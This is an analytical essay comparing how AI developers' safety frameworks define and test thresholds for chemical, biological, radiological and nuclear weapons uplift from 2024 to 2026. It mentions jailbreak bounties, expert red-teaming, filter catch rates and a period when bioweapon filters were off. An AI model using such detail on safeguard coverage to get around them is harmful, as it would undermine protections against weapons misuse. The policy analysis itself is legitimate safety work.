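In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives expected coming models to reach the high-risk level for biological weapons. On July 17, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated the product as High in the biological and chemical category under the new threshold.

In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it made the decision as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and the new one was slightly better. Each recent improvement had looked small, but OpenAI believed that enough of them could push a model past the threshold.

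OpenAI described the High threshold there as meaningfully helping a novice "to create severe biological harm", without mentioning chemical weapons. It also repeated the policy from footnote 5 almost word for word. All seven entries in its overview of biological and chemical tests deal with biology:

| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
| Long written questions on making a biological threat | Above 20% at each of five stages |
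| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | No better than earlier models, but above the average human score of 40% |
| 108 questions on fixing laboratory protocols | Best of OpenAI's models, but below the median of 42% for 19 scientists with PhDs |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | Above the 63% that marks the 80th percentile of PhD experts, below the 80% that experts reached by consensus |
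| Experts trying to design a novel biological threat | No significant uplift beyond existing resources, and no conversation rated Critical |
| Assessment by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | On ten very hard questions, 4 correct against an average of 1.5 for the earlier model o3 |
| Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts using the model for three to five hours each | An average success rating of about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried |

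The results are mixed, which explains why OpenAI called the decision precautionary. The seven experts thought the model could considerably help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, but they also found errors that could set a partly trained person back by months. For the design exercise, the outside firm Signature Science supplied both biosecurity and chemistry experts, but the scenarios they wrote concerned biological threats.

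OpenAI also ran a small trial with people who had no background in biology. They took one quiz with ChatGPT agent and another with only search engines and other ordinary resources. On questions about a plant toxin, people with the model averaged 50.5% and people without it 44.7%. On questions about a bacterium, the figures were 36.9% and 37.8%. OpenAI designed the trial to detect only a large effect and found none. Participants used a version with safeguards, so the trial is weak evidence of what the model could do without them. None of the published tests came closer to chemistry than the toxin questions.

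The safeguards OpenAI described also focused on biology. An automated filter first flags conversations related to biology. A second model then compares the flagged content with a taxonomy of biological threats to determine whether the user may see it. In testing, the filter caught 96% of biology-related content, and the second model caught about 84% of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set. If the filter worked correctly, a question about a chemical weapon with no connection to biology would never reach the second model. The sixteen specialists who tried to get around the safeguards all had PhDs relevant to biosafety, and the US and UK government testers worked on biological questions that OpenAI had given them.

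OpenAI may still have had safeguards against chemical weapons. It trains its models to refuse requests for help with violence in general, and it left details that might help attackers out of the public summary. But in footnote 5, OpenAI had promised safeguards against both biological and chemical threats, and the published account gives evidence of specialised safeguards only against biological ones. A reader can't tell whether OpenAI kept the chemical part of the promise by other means or put it off.

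### Reactions to the change

The decision to drop nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked list attracted little attention. The Decoder's summary of the revision listed the new Tracked Categories and several of the Research Categories without mentioning nuclear weapons. Critics were more concerned that OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework and made autonomous replication a Research Category. Even some of the harshest critics of those changes accepted the narrower weapons category, reasoning that biology is by far the biggest of the four threats and that developers have to set priorities.

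Stein-Perlman thought the new structure was more sensible than the old one and the Research Categories seemed good, but gave no opinion on the change from CBRN to biology and chemistry. Some of the post's wider criticisms still apply to nuclear weapons, which are now a Research Category. OpenAI promises to publish test results only for Tracked Categories, and it's unclear whether or when it will measure capabilities in the Research Categories.

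Stein-Perlman was also fairly relaxed about biological and chemical misuse, at least when a company runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it, reasoning that small-scale misuse would probably happen and be noticed before anything large. This argument is more persuasive for chemical weapons than for biological ones, because a single release of a contagious agent could spread widely before anyone traced it to a chatbot.

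### The framework since 2025

OpenAI committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, and on August 18, 2026, it announced a rewrite. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer suits the systems it is building. Its reasons concerned cybersecurity. During a test, an unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an upcoming model called Astra looked as if it might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI discussed both in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post published the same day.

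The April 2025 version remained in use in the meantime. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, linking to the existing framework as the basis for the decision. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which it assessed as High but not Critical in the biological and chemical category.

The tests for Critical capability had changed by then, but they still concerned biology. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new test in which the model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. Astra scored 13.13, and a score of 9.40 would have suggested Critical capability (lower is better). OpenAI was also retiring two older tests of biological design. Astra scored 0% on picking out the protein that binds to a target, against an indicative threshold of 30%, and about 11% on designing stretches of DNA, against a threshold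 of 90%. These two scores don't cover chemical weapons, and they are weak evidence of what Astra can't do because OpenAI had found flaws in both tests.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewritten framework, so the biological and chemical category is still in place. OpenAI's announced reasons for the rewrite don't suggest a return to CBRN, although the company uses that term in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements.

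## Anthropic's change from CBRN to chemical and biological weapons in 2026

Anthropic kept chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one category throughout 2025, while Meta and OpenAI were adopting narrower categories. On March 31, two weeks before OpenAI split its category, Anthropic issued version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which added another CBRN threshold. The 2024 threshold covered models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds, and the new one covered models that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources.

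In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. It could still rule this out for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. The threshold for these safeguards covered CBRN weapons, but the evidence came from biology. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the tests included several sets of virology tasks and a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon.

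The CBRN safeguards also mostly concerned biology. Anthropic pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on a whole range of questions. The researchers try their techniques on eight harmful questions, all about biology. Anthropic later described the ASL-3 deployment standard as primarily about chemical and biological weapons. It had been running the safeguards for nine months when it changed the category's name.

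### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to certain safeguards at each threshold, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: test results had been too ambiguous to persuade others to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Its example of ambiguous results was biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests. Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and stronger models are available by the time such studies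 finish.

None of this explains why the policy stopped covering radiological and nuclear weapons, and the announcement didn't mention the change. It appears in the list of thresholds, where Anthropic named four risks: producing non-novel chemical or biological weapons, producing novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research and development.

Anthropic calls the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. They are unrelated to Meta's outcomes CB 1 to CB 3, and novel weapons fall under CB-2 in Anthropic's framework but CB 3 in Meta's.

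CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, "chemical and/or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The 2024 CBRN threshold described the same people and the same kind of help. Read literally, CB-1 would cover a model that helps only with chemical weapons, as would OpenAI's High threshold.

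Anthropic's remaining commitments depend on the new list. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic makes no such commitment for a model that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Under the 2024 policy, such a model would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, but it only has to cover the four listed risks.

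Nuclear weapons could still come under the policy indirectly, through the threshold for automated research. That threshold applies to fields in which fast progress could threaten international security, and Anthropic gives weapons development as an example. For now, Anthropic evaluates models against this threshold only on AI research. Its separate Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, still prohibits CBRN uses.

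### The reason in footnote 24

Anthropic explained the change in footnote 24 of the February Risk Report. It wrote that its threat modelling had led it to focus "for the time being" on chemical and biological weapons, as the most relevant to the risk from AI models. It said that knowledge can speed up the development of these weapons much more than it can for radiological and nuclear threats, which are "more bottlenecked by access to materials". It added that it was still working with the US Department of Energy on nuclear risks.

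Anthropic explained its change better than Meta or OpenAI had by then. Meta had given no explanation, and OpenAI's reasons barely applied to radiological weapons. Anthropic's reason applies to both nuclear and radiological weapons and concerns the one thing a language model can supply.

However, Anthropic's argument depends on how much of an obstacle materials are, and the company didn't say how large the obstacle has to be to exclude a type of weapon. Controls on ingredients are an obstacle to chemical weapons too. Chemical weapons probably do depend more on knowledge than radiological ones, but someone could accept everything in footnote 24 and still want a separate category for biological weapons.

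The argument is also weaker for states than for terrorists. A small group has almost no chance of obtaining plutonium, but a government may already have nuclear facilities, or be able to build them, and could then be held back by a lack of expertise. Anthropic had added a threshold for state programmes only eleven months earlier, and it still considered such programmes when discussing novel weapons, citing a US State Department report as credible evidence of secret chemical and biological ones. Obtaining material is a serious obstacle for states seeking nuclear weapons too, so the exclusion may still be right, but Anthropic didn't discuss how its reasoning changes when the attacker is a government.

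The same Risk Report still uses the old category in its discussion of jailbreaks, where it describes an attacker seeking help with "a CBRN weapon of concern".

### Four criteria for choosing threats

In an appendix to the Risk Report, Anthropic set out how it decides which threats to prioritise. Like Meta, it preferred to study a few risks closely instead of spreading its effort over many. It considers:

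- The likely damage. Anthropic looks for threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood. Sometimes it makes a rough estimate of expected damage, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability and added up, and sometimes it reasons informally.
- The role of AI. The model must clearly add to the risk that already exists from other technologies and background conditions.
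- History. A kind of attack that has been rare or not very damaging gets lower priority, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern.
- Additional factors, such as whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether there would be early warning signs. The less warning there would be, the stronger the case for prevention.

Meta and OpenAI wrote their criteria as conditions that a risk has to satisfy, but Anthropic's are considerations to weigh against each other. A threat can therefore qualify despite a low probability if its potential damage is enormous. Anthropic justified including novel weapons this way. It considered an attack with one highly unlikely, because a well-resourced programme would have to try to develop the weapon, succeed, and then release it.

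Anthropic also has no equivalent of OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable. It included the threat from novel weapons even though it called that threat inherently difficult to connect to tests of a model's abilities. OpenAI had kept nuclear weapons off its tracked list partly because it couldn't study them fully, which wouldn't have been a reason to exclude them under Anthropic's criteria.

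Nuclear weapons meet the criteria for damage and difficulty of responding after the event reasonably well. They poorly meet the criteria for likelihood, at least for terrorists, and for the role of AI, which footnote 24 discusses. Radiological weapons also meet the damage criterion less well than nuclear weapons.

Chemical weapons are again the harder category to justify. Anthropic noted that terrorists had used both chemical and biological weapons, but rarely and with limited casualties, so both initially do poorly on the historical test. It answered this objection for biological weapons by arguing that natural pandemics show how much harm a pathogen can do, and that AI might remove the lack of knowledge that has held attackers back. It said only that past chemical attacks had been extremely damaging, though the risk was lower than for biological weapons.

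The inclusion of chemistry looks stranger because the list omits cyber attacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August edition, the commentator Zvi (2026) found this omission odd but understood the argument that cyber attacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own. Chemical weapons might not meet that standard either.

### Biology before chemistry

OpenAI had said in a footnote that biological threats were potentially more severe than chemical ones. Anthropic went further and explained why, for now, it gives priority to biological threats that could cause a pandemic. It reasons that a pandemic would do so much damage that the expected harm is substantial even if few people ever try to cause one, and that the main obstacles to causing one are knowledge, skill and automation, all of which AI could help with.

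Anthropic thought chemical weapons were less likely to lead to a catastrophe of similar size attributable to AI. An attacker using chemical weapons would probably need many smaller attacks to do that much harm, which would give the authorities opportunities to detect the campaign before it became catastrophic. Anthropic developed these views with experts from SecureBio and the consulting firm Deloitte, and drew on a Frontier Model Forum workshop. Anthropic intends to keep examining chemical threats.

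The argument about detection is sensible, because catching the attackers ends a chemical campaign, while a contagious disease can keep spreading. Attackers could try to strike many places at once before being caught, but they would need more people and material in advance, which would make them easier to detect. The argument shows that a single chemical attack would fall well short of a pandemic, but it doesn't show that the attack would be minor.

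Whether that counts under CB-1 depends on what "catastrophic" means. In 2023, Anthropic set the scale at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which a very large chemical attack might reach. In version 3.0, Anthropic gave no figures and described catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms from AI, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A single chemical attack is unlikely to cause harm that severe. If Anthropic applies this definition to CB-1, chemical weapons would qualify only through the long series of attacks that it considers likely to be detected.

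Anthropic's assumptions about safeguards also come from biology. It expects an attacker without expertise to need a model's help over weeks or months, because making a biological weapon is long and complex. It is therefore most concerned about jailbreaks that work reliably on many questions, and less about those that work only briefly. It acknowledges that a shorter exchange might also help someone, and that it would then be less confident in its safeguards. But it does not discuss whether a chemical project would require help for as long, so its reasoning about jailbreaks may not apply to chemical weapons.

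Like OpenAI in its tests, Anthropic took success in biology as success for chemical and biological weapons together when it assessed a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that accompanies the policy. In February, Anthropic aimed to find jailbreaks in its filters at least as well as all its outside researchers combined, with a focus on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed the goal on October 6, almost three months early. The company had built an automated system and compared it with bounties it ran between April and September on its filters for biological weapons.

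### The novel-weapons threshold in versions 3.3 and 3.4

Anthropic has not changed CB-1 since February, but it has rewritten CB-2, the novel-weapons threshold. According to the change log, version 3.3, which took effect on May 26, 2026, revised this threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". None of the five changes Anthropic lists for version 3.4, which followed on July 8, concerns chemical or biological weapons, so the current wording of CB-2 must date from May.

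| Part of CB-2 | Version 3.0 (February) | Version 3.4 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| What the model does | Significantly helps them make or obtain the weapon and deploy it | Takes the place of scarce experts, so that the team can complete the whole process from design to deployment |
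| Point of comparison | None given | What the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Size of the potential harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic explains in a footnote that there are perhaps only hundreds of these scarce experts in the world. A team would normally have to recruit one, and a model reaches CB-2 if it lets the team do without one.

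One of these changes makes the threshold easier to cross, and another makes it harder. The required level of harm is lower, so a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 now counts, when previously it had to be far worse. But significant help from the model is no longer enough. A model that saved an expert team years of work but still left it needing a leading specialist could have crossed the February threshold if the weapon was destructive enough, but would not cross the present one.

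Anthropic has since relied on that distinction. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) covers the company's second Risk Report, published on August 14. In the report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors, but concluded that they don't meet the new threshold. They might not have met the February threshold either, since it also required the potential for harm far beyond COVID-19. But significant uplift would have satisfied one of that threshold's two requirements, and it goes much less far toward meeting the new one.

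There is a reasonable case for the new wording. "Significantly help" could describe anything from a good literature search to the design of the weapon itself, and Anthropic had already found in biology that vague thresholds lead to inconclusive results. Whether a team still needs a particular kind of specialist is a more concrete test. However, danger could increase greatly before any model crosses the threshold, since a model could make existing specialists several times more productive without replacing them.

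### Could a chemical weapon be as bad as COVID-19?

Both versions of CB-2 refer to chemical and biological weapons, but it would be very hard for a chemical weapon to meet the comparison with COVID-19. In the February Risk Report, Anthropic cited estimates that the pandemic caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and reduced economic output by about $13.8 trillion.

If a new chemical weapon killed 10,000 people in one attack, far more than any terrorist chemical attack has killed, attackers would have to repeat the attack 700 times to reach even the lower estimate of deaths. With a more toxic substance, they would need less for each victim, but they would still have to expose millions of people to it. With a pathogen, they would only have to infect the first few people, who could then spread it. A state with a large arsenal and an air force might be able to kill millions of people with chemical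 weapons, but Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars.

Anthropic argues that chemical attackers would probably be discovered before a long series of attacks became catastrophic. If so, they would be even more likely to be discovered before the attacks did as much harm as a pandemic.

Chemical attacks could slightly more plausibly match COVID-19's economic damage than its death toll. Anthropic refers to "consequences", which need not mean deaths, and to events in the plural, so a series of attacks might count. Fear of further attacks could close public places and disrupt trade far from the original sites. But the losses from COVID-19 came from the shutdown of large parts of the world economy and continued for years. A chemical campaign could conceivably have a similar effect, but only if the public reaction were very strong and lasting.

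A novel chemical weapon could therefore meet the threshold in theory, but it is hard to describe a plausible case. The February wording, which required damage far beyond COVID-19, made this even harder. Including chemistry in CB-2 seems to have almost no practical effect. Meta reached the same result more openly by limiting its novel-weapons outcome to biological weapons.

Anthropic doesn't always pair chemical and biological weapons. When Anthropic (2026) proposed legal obligations for frontier developers in June, it named one of the four risk categories "biological weapons".

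### Rulings on CB-1 and CB-2

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its models with ASL-3 protections, including Claude Opus 4.6, potentially met CB-1, though the company was highly uncertain. It judged that none of its models met CB-2. It rated the remaining risk from non-novel weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

Anthropic's position on CB-1 soon became firmer. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed the threshold. It could save even experts a substantial amount of time and was good at combining knowledge from different fields. Anthropic didn't move to a new level of protection, because it had been applying ASL-3 safeguards to its strongest models as a precaution since May 2025.

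Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (August 2026) corrected the first. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had found that its filters for biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access during that period and generated some 133 million exchanges. Many of the firms that supplied the contractors had no screening that could have stopped even the kind of attacker CB-1 describes.

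Anthropic searched the transcripts for harmful biological content using another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk in February from very low to low, because its first report hadn't considered these platforms. The Next Web describes the search as one for biological content, so the result is less reassuring about chemical weapons.

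Anthropic rated the risks from both non-novel and novel weapons as low for the period up to mid-July. A news story on Webull notes that Anthropic again emphasised its uncertainty about novel weapons. The models had become more capable, but the rating for novel weapons was the same as in February.

Anthropic later concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, says that Anthropic relied on both automated tests and tests involving people. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of appeared in the May system card for Claude Opus 4.8. In that test, the model had to design sequences of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information.

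Anthropic's policy page, updated on December 2, 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current. Radiological and nuclear weapons therefore remain outside the thresholds, just over nine months after Anthropic set them aside "for the time being".

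## Developers that kept all four weapons or tracked biology alone

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI and Anthropic by widening its weapons category. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2024), published on May 17, 2024, set weapons thresholds for biology only. Version 2.0, published on February 4, 2025, introduced a CBRN category, which the company still uses. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also group all four weapons together, while a few smaller developers name only biology.

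### Google DeepMind's move from biology to CBRN

Google DeepMind's category in 2024 was biosecurity, with two thresholds that the company calls Critical Capability Levels. One covered models that could significantly help non-experts develop known biological threats, and the other covered models that could help people with PhDs develop novel ones. Google DeepMind argued that a lack of knowledge kept many dangerous agents out of non-experts' reach, and that a language model could supply that knowledge. Anthropic relied on much the same argument in 2026 when it dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its safety framework.

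Google DeepMind listed chemical, radiological and nuclear capabilities only as "potential candidates for inclusion", though it wrote that its existing tests already covered them. In 2024 it was therefore testing for all four types of weapon, but of the four, only a result in biology could trigger the safeguards in its framework.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) replaced the two biological thresholds with a single CBRN threshold. A model crossed it if it significantly helped an attacker with few resources use "dual-use scientific protocols" (procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses) in a way that substantially increased the attacker's ability to cause mass casualties.

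Google DeepMind didn't explain the change in the body of the document. It probably saw little reason to keep three weapons outside the framework when it was already testing for them, and legal duties may since have given it another reason to keep the CBRN label. But the new threshold suited some of the four weapons better than others. Scientific protocols are used mostly in biology and chemistry laboratories, and a dirty bomb would probably not kill many people. Although the framework now covered more kinds of weapon, it covered fewer kinds of attacker, because Google DeepMind had dropped the 2024 threshold for experts working on novel biological threats.

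Version 3.0, dated September 22, 2025, introduced the present wording. A model crosses the threshold if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and this results in additional expected harm on a severe scale. The baseline is what those actors could do without generative AI. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) said it wanted to address risks in proportion to their severity.

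Expected harm depends on likelihood, so a model that helps with the rest of a nuclear weapon adds little expected harm if the attackers have almost no chance of obtaining plutonium. Google DeepMind can therefore account for the shortage of material when it assesses a model, whereas OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic treated the shortage as a reason to leave nuclear weapons out of their thresholds. If the facts changed, for example because a model could help attackers obtain material, Google DeepMind's assessment would reflect the change without a revision to the framework. But outsiders can't check the estimates, because the framework doesn't describe the reference scenarios or give the number that concern each weapon.

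The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated April 17, 2026, keeps this threshold and adds a lower one, the CBRN Tracked Capability Level (unrelated to OpenAI's Tracked Categories). A model reaches the lower level if its help creates a material risk of CBRN attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm".

This addition matters most for chemical and radiological weapons. A chemical attack that killed dozens of people might not count as severe in a framework written with pandemics in mind, but the new lower level can cover it. Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "significant" or "severe", just as Anthropic doesn't put one on "catastrophic". Before releasing a model that reaches the lower level, Google DeepMind must make the remaining risk acceptable. It requires a safety case (a structured argument that the safeguards are sufficient) only at the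 higher level.

### Which weapons Google DeepMind tests for

Google DeepMind's published tests didn't immediately match the new category. The AI Agent Index quotes the company's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which describes the model's detailed technical knowledge of "biological, radiological and nuclear domains" but leaves out chemistry. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), which compares developers' tests, lists expert-led assessments in the same three fields. The model also took three public multiple-choice tests, one of which includes chemistry questions. But for a time Google DeepMind reported expert assessments of radiological and nuclear risks, which OpenAI had just stopped tracking, and none of chemical risks, which OpenAI still tracked.

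By November 2025, Google DeepMind's assessments covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a red-teaming exercise in which experts wrote attack scenarios for each type of weapon and divided them into stages. For each stage, they summarised what an attacker could find on the internet, then tried to get something more useful from the model.

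The experts found minimal uplift in all four fields. In biology, chemistry and radiology, the model mostly saved time by pulling public information together, and its answers lacked workable detail. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable, but contained little that wasn't already on the web. This fits OpenAI's observation that basic information about nuclear weapons design is public. Because the experts were comparing the model with the web, the result doesn't show that it would fail on the secret parts.

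Google DeepMind also hired outside testers, and separated their work on chemical and biological risks from their work on radiological and nuclear risks, as OpenAI had done in its framework. The chemical and biological testers found that the model might save trained people time, but that it gave less trained people minimal help and sometimes made things worse for them. The radiological and nuclear testers rated its potential for misuse as "moderate", the second of four levels, and thought its answers were too incomplete to provide significant uplift.

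Biology still got more attention than the other fields. The public benchmarks in the report cover biology and chemistry, and one of them tests whether a model can troubleshoot virology experiments. Google DeepMind also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices attempted physical laboratory work in a biological scenario. Some had language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others had only the internet. Google DeepMind described no equivalent trial for the other three weapons.

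The revised threshold may have affected the result more than the number of weapons did. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the CBRN alert threshold, which Google DeepMind sets below the actual threshold as an early warning. At first the company couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the actual threshold too, but it later concluded that it hadn't. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on virology, yet it didn't reach the alert threshold under the new rules. Those rules may be better calibrated to real-world harm, as Google DeepMind said, but because they changed, a newer model's lower rating isn't evidence that it knows less.

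Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) also splits the two pairs of weapons. The company assesses both the model's capabilities and how much misuse its safeguards cover under the heading of CBRN, but the section on jailbreak resistance is headed "Chemical & Biological Harm".

### Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' frameworks as they stood in December 2025. METR is a research group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Six of the twelve developers used the term CBRN: Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, the chipmaker NVIDIA, and Anthropic, which changed its category two months later.

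Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI's separate legal document has the same name) covers significant uplift to anyone trying to develop and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It has four levels of risk, and they closely resemble the ones in OpenAI's 2023 beta:

- At the medium level, a model gives experts some help with a known threat.
- At the high level, it gives meaningful uplift either to an expert working on a novel threat or to someone with moderate skills, such as a science education, working on a known one.
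- At the critical level, it gives meaningful uplift to an expert developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or significantly lowers the barriers for people with little skill.

Microsoft's framework defines a low-risk model as one that gives no answer or only public information. Microsoft has therefore kept a structure that OpenAI abandoned in April 2025, and it still rates as high risk a model that helps an expert develop a novel weapon of moderate danger.

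Amazon's category is "CBRN Weapons Proliferation". Its threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum quoted in May 2025, requires expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon". The uplift must exceed what other publicly available research or tools provide, so the baseline rises as those tools improve, as it does in Meta's uplift studies. The Forum called this problem a "shifting goalpost".

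Amazon and Microsoft use the same category name, but their thresholds treat nuclear weapons very differently. Instruction alone can't give a non-expert the scarce material a nuclear weapon requires, so on a literal reading, including nuclear weapons in Amazon's threshold has almost no effect. Microsoft's threshold requires only meaningful uplift to a person's ability to develop and deliver a weapon, so very good help with design might count even if the person never obtained the material. Amazon's position is therefore closer to OpenAI's than its category name suggests.

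It is harder to find out what either company tests. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues) treated CBRN as one of three high-risk domains and combined automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies across them. That doesn't show how much work went into each weapon. In July 2026, Gupta, a member of that team, and ten co-authors still used the four-weapon category in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, 2026), which proposed a new way of measuring uplift. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a breakdown by weapon.

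xAI, the developer of Grok, includes CBRN weapons in a broad category of malicious use, alongside cyber weapons. METR noted that xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company wrote that it adds safeguards against requests that lower the barriers to any of the four weapons. A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described a test of whether the model refuses to assist with serious crimes, with all four weapons on the list of topics.

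Refusal tests are much easier to extend to new weapons than capability tests, because a tester needs only a request that the model should clearly refuse and doesn't have to know whether the answer would work. xAI's test, like OpenAI's refusal tests on nuclear questions, doesn't measure capability.

### Frameworks that name only biology

Two developers in METR's comparison limited their weapons thresholds to biology. Magic, a company that builds coding models, listed "Biological Weapons Assistance" as a potential threat in its AGI Readiness Policy. Its example is a model that helps a non-expert synthesise a viable pandemic agent or helps an expert synthesise a novel biological threat. The non-expert case covers only some biological weapons, because an agent that doesn't spread between people can't cause a pandemic. Magic promised to develop detailed tests before it deployed frontier coding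 models.

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, included biological threats and offensive cybersecurity in its initial list of capabilities to monitor. A model would cross G42's biological threshold if it let someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon, or helped design new ones with much greater potential for damage. G42 also said it needed to develop measures for specialised biological design tools, although there was less research to draw on.

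Two other developers are harder to classify. Naver, the South Korean internet company, gives "biochemical weaponization" as an example of misuse but sets no capability thresholds. Cohere, a Canadian developer, has no weapons category and concentrates on harms such as malware and child sexual exploitation.

At least one Chinese developer also groups chemical and biological risks together. Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, and applied it to a range of models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025). The report treats "biological and chemical risks" as one of seven areas. The laboratory examines where a model is deployed, who or what poses the threat, and which capabilities make the harm possible. The answers could differ for chemical and biological weapons, but the laboratory put both in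 the same area, as OpenAI had done three months earlier.

The Frontier Model Forum treated biology by itself in its brief of May 12, 2025. It listed abilities that would suggest a model had crossed the common threshold of significantly helping non-experts. These included assessing ideas for a biological threat, helping obtain materials and equipment, troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and doing biological research independently. The Forum also warned that information alone might not be enough, since an attacker still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It concluded that crossing the threshold should mainly lead to further assessment or stronger safeguards.

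The Forum saw obtaining material as an obstacle in biology too, but it proposed testing whether a model could help people overcome it. Meta and Anthropic instead cited a shortage of material as a reason to set no threshold for nuclear weapons. The difference in how hard the materials are to obtain probably justifies the different treatment.

The Forum's appendix lists six members' "bio thresholds", most of which also covered other weapons. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft wrote theirs for CBRN weapons, OpenAI and Meta included chemical weapons, and the text quoted from Google DeepMind named no weapon. METR likewise put the CBRN thresholds under the heading "Biological Weapons Assistance". It is fair to count a CBRN threshold as covering biology, because a model that enables someone to make a biological weapon has also enabled them to make a CBRN weapon. But agreement about biology isn't evidence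 that the companies agree about chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the brief gives no reason to think they do.

### How far the labels predict the tests

The dates below are for the framework or report, except for Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Naver, G42 and Magic, where they are for METR's comparison. "Unclear" means the company doesn't appear to have published a breakdown by weapon.

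| Developer and date | Category name | Weapons named in the threshold or category | Weapons tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | CBRN | All four | All four, with most detail on biology (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | CBRN weapons | All four | Unclear |
| Amazon, December 2025 | CBRN weapons proliferation | All four | CBRN as a group; breakdown unclear |
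| xAI, December 2025 | Malicious use | All four | All four in refusal tests (September 2025) |
| NVIDIA, December 2025 | CBRN | All four, but no capability threshold | Unclear |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical or biological weapons | Chemical and biological | Mostly biological |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical | Both at High, mainly biological at Critical | Biological |
| Meta, April 2026 | Chemical and biological | Both for known weapons, biological only for novel ones | Reported as one domain; the published refusal targets concern biology |
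| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Biological and chemical risks | Both | Both, as one area |
| Naver, December 2025 | Misuse | "Biochemical", as an example | Unclear |
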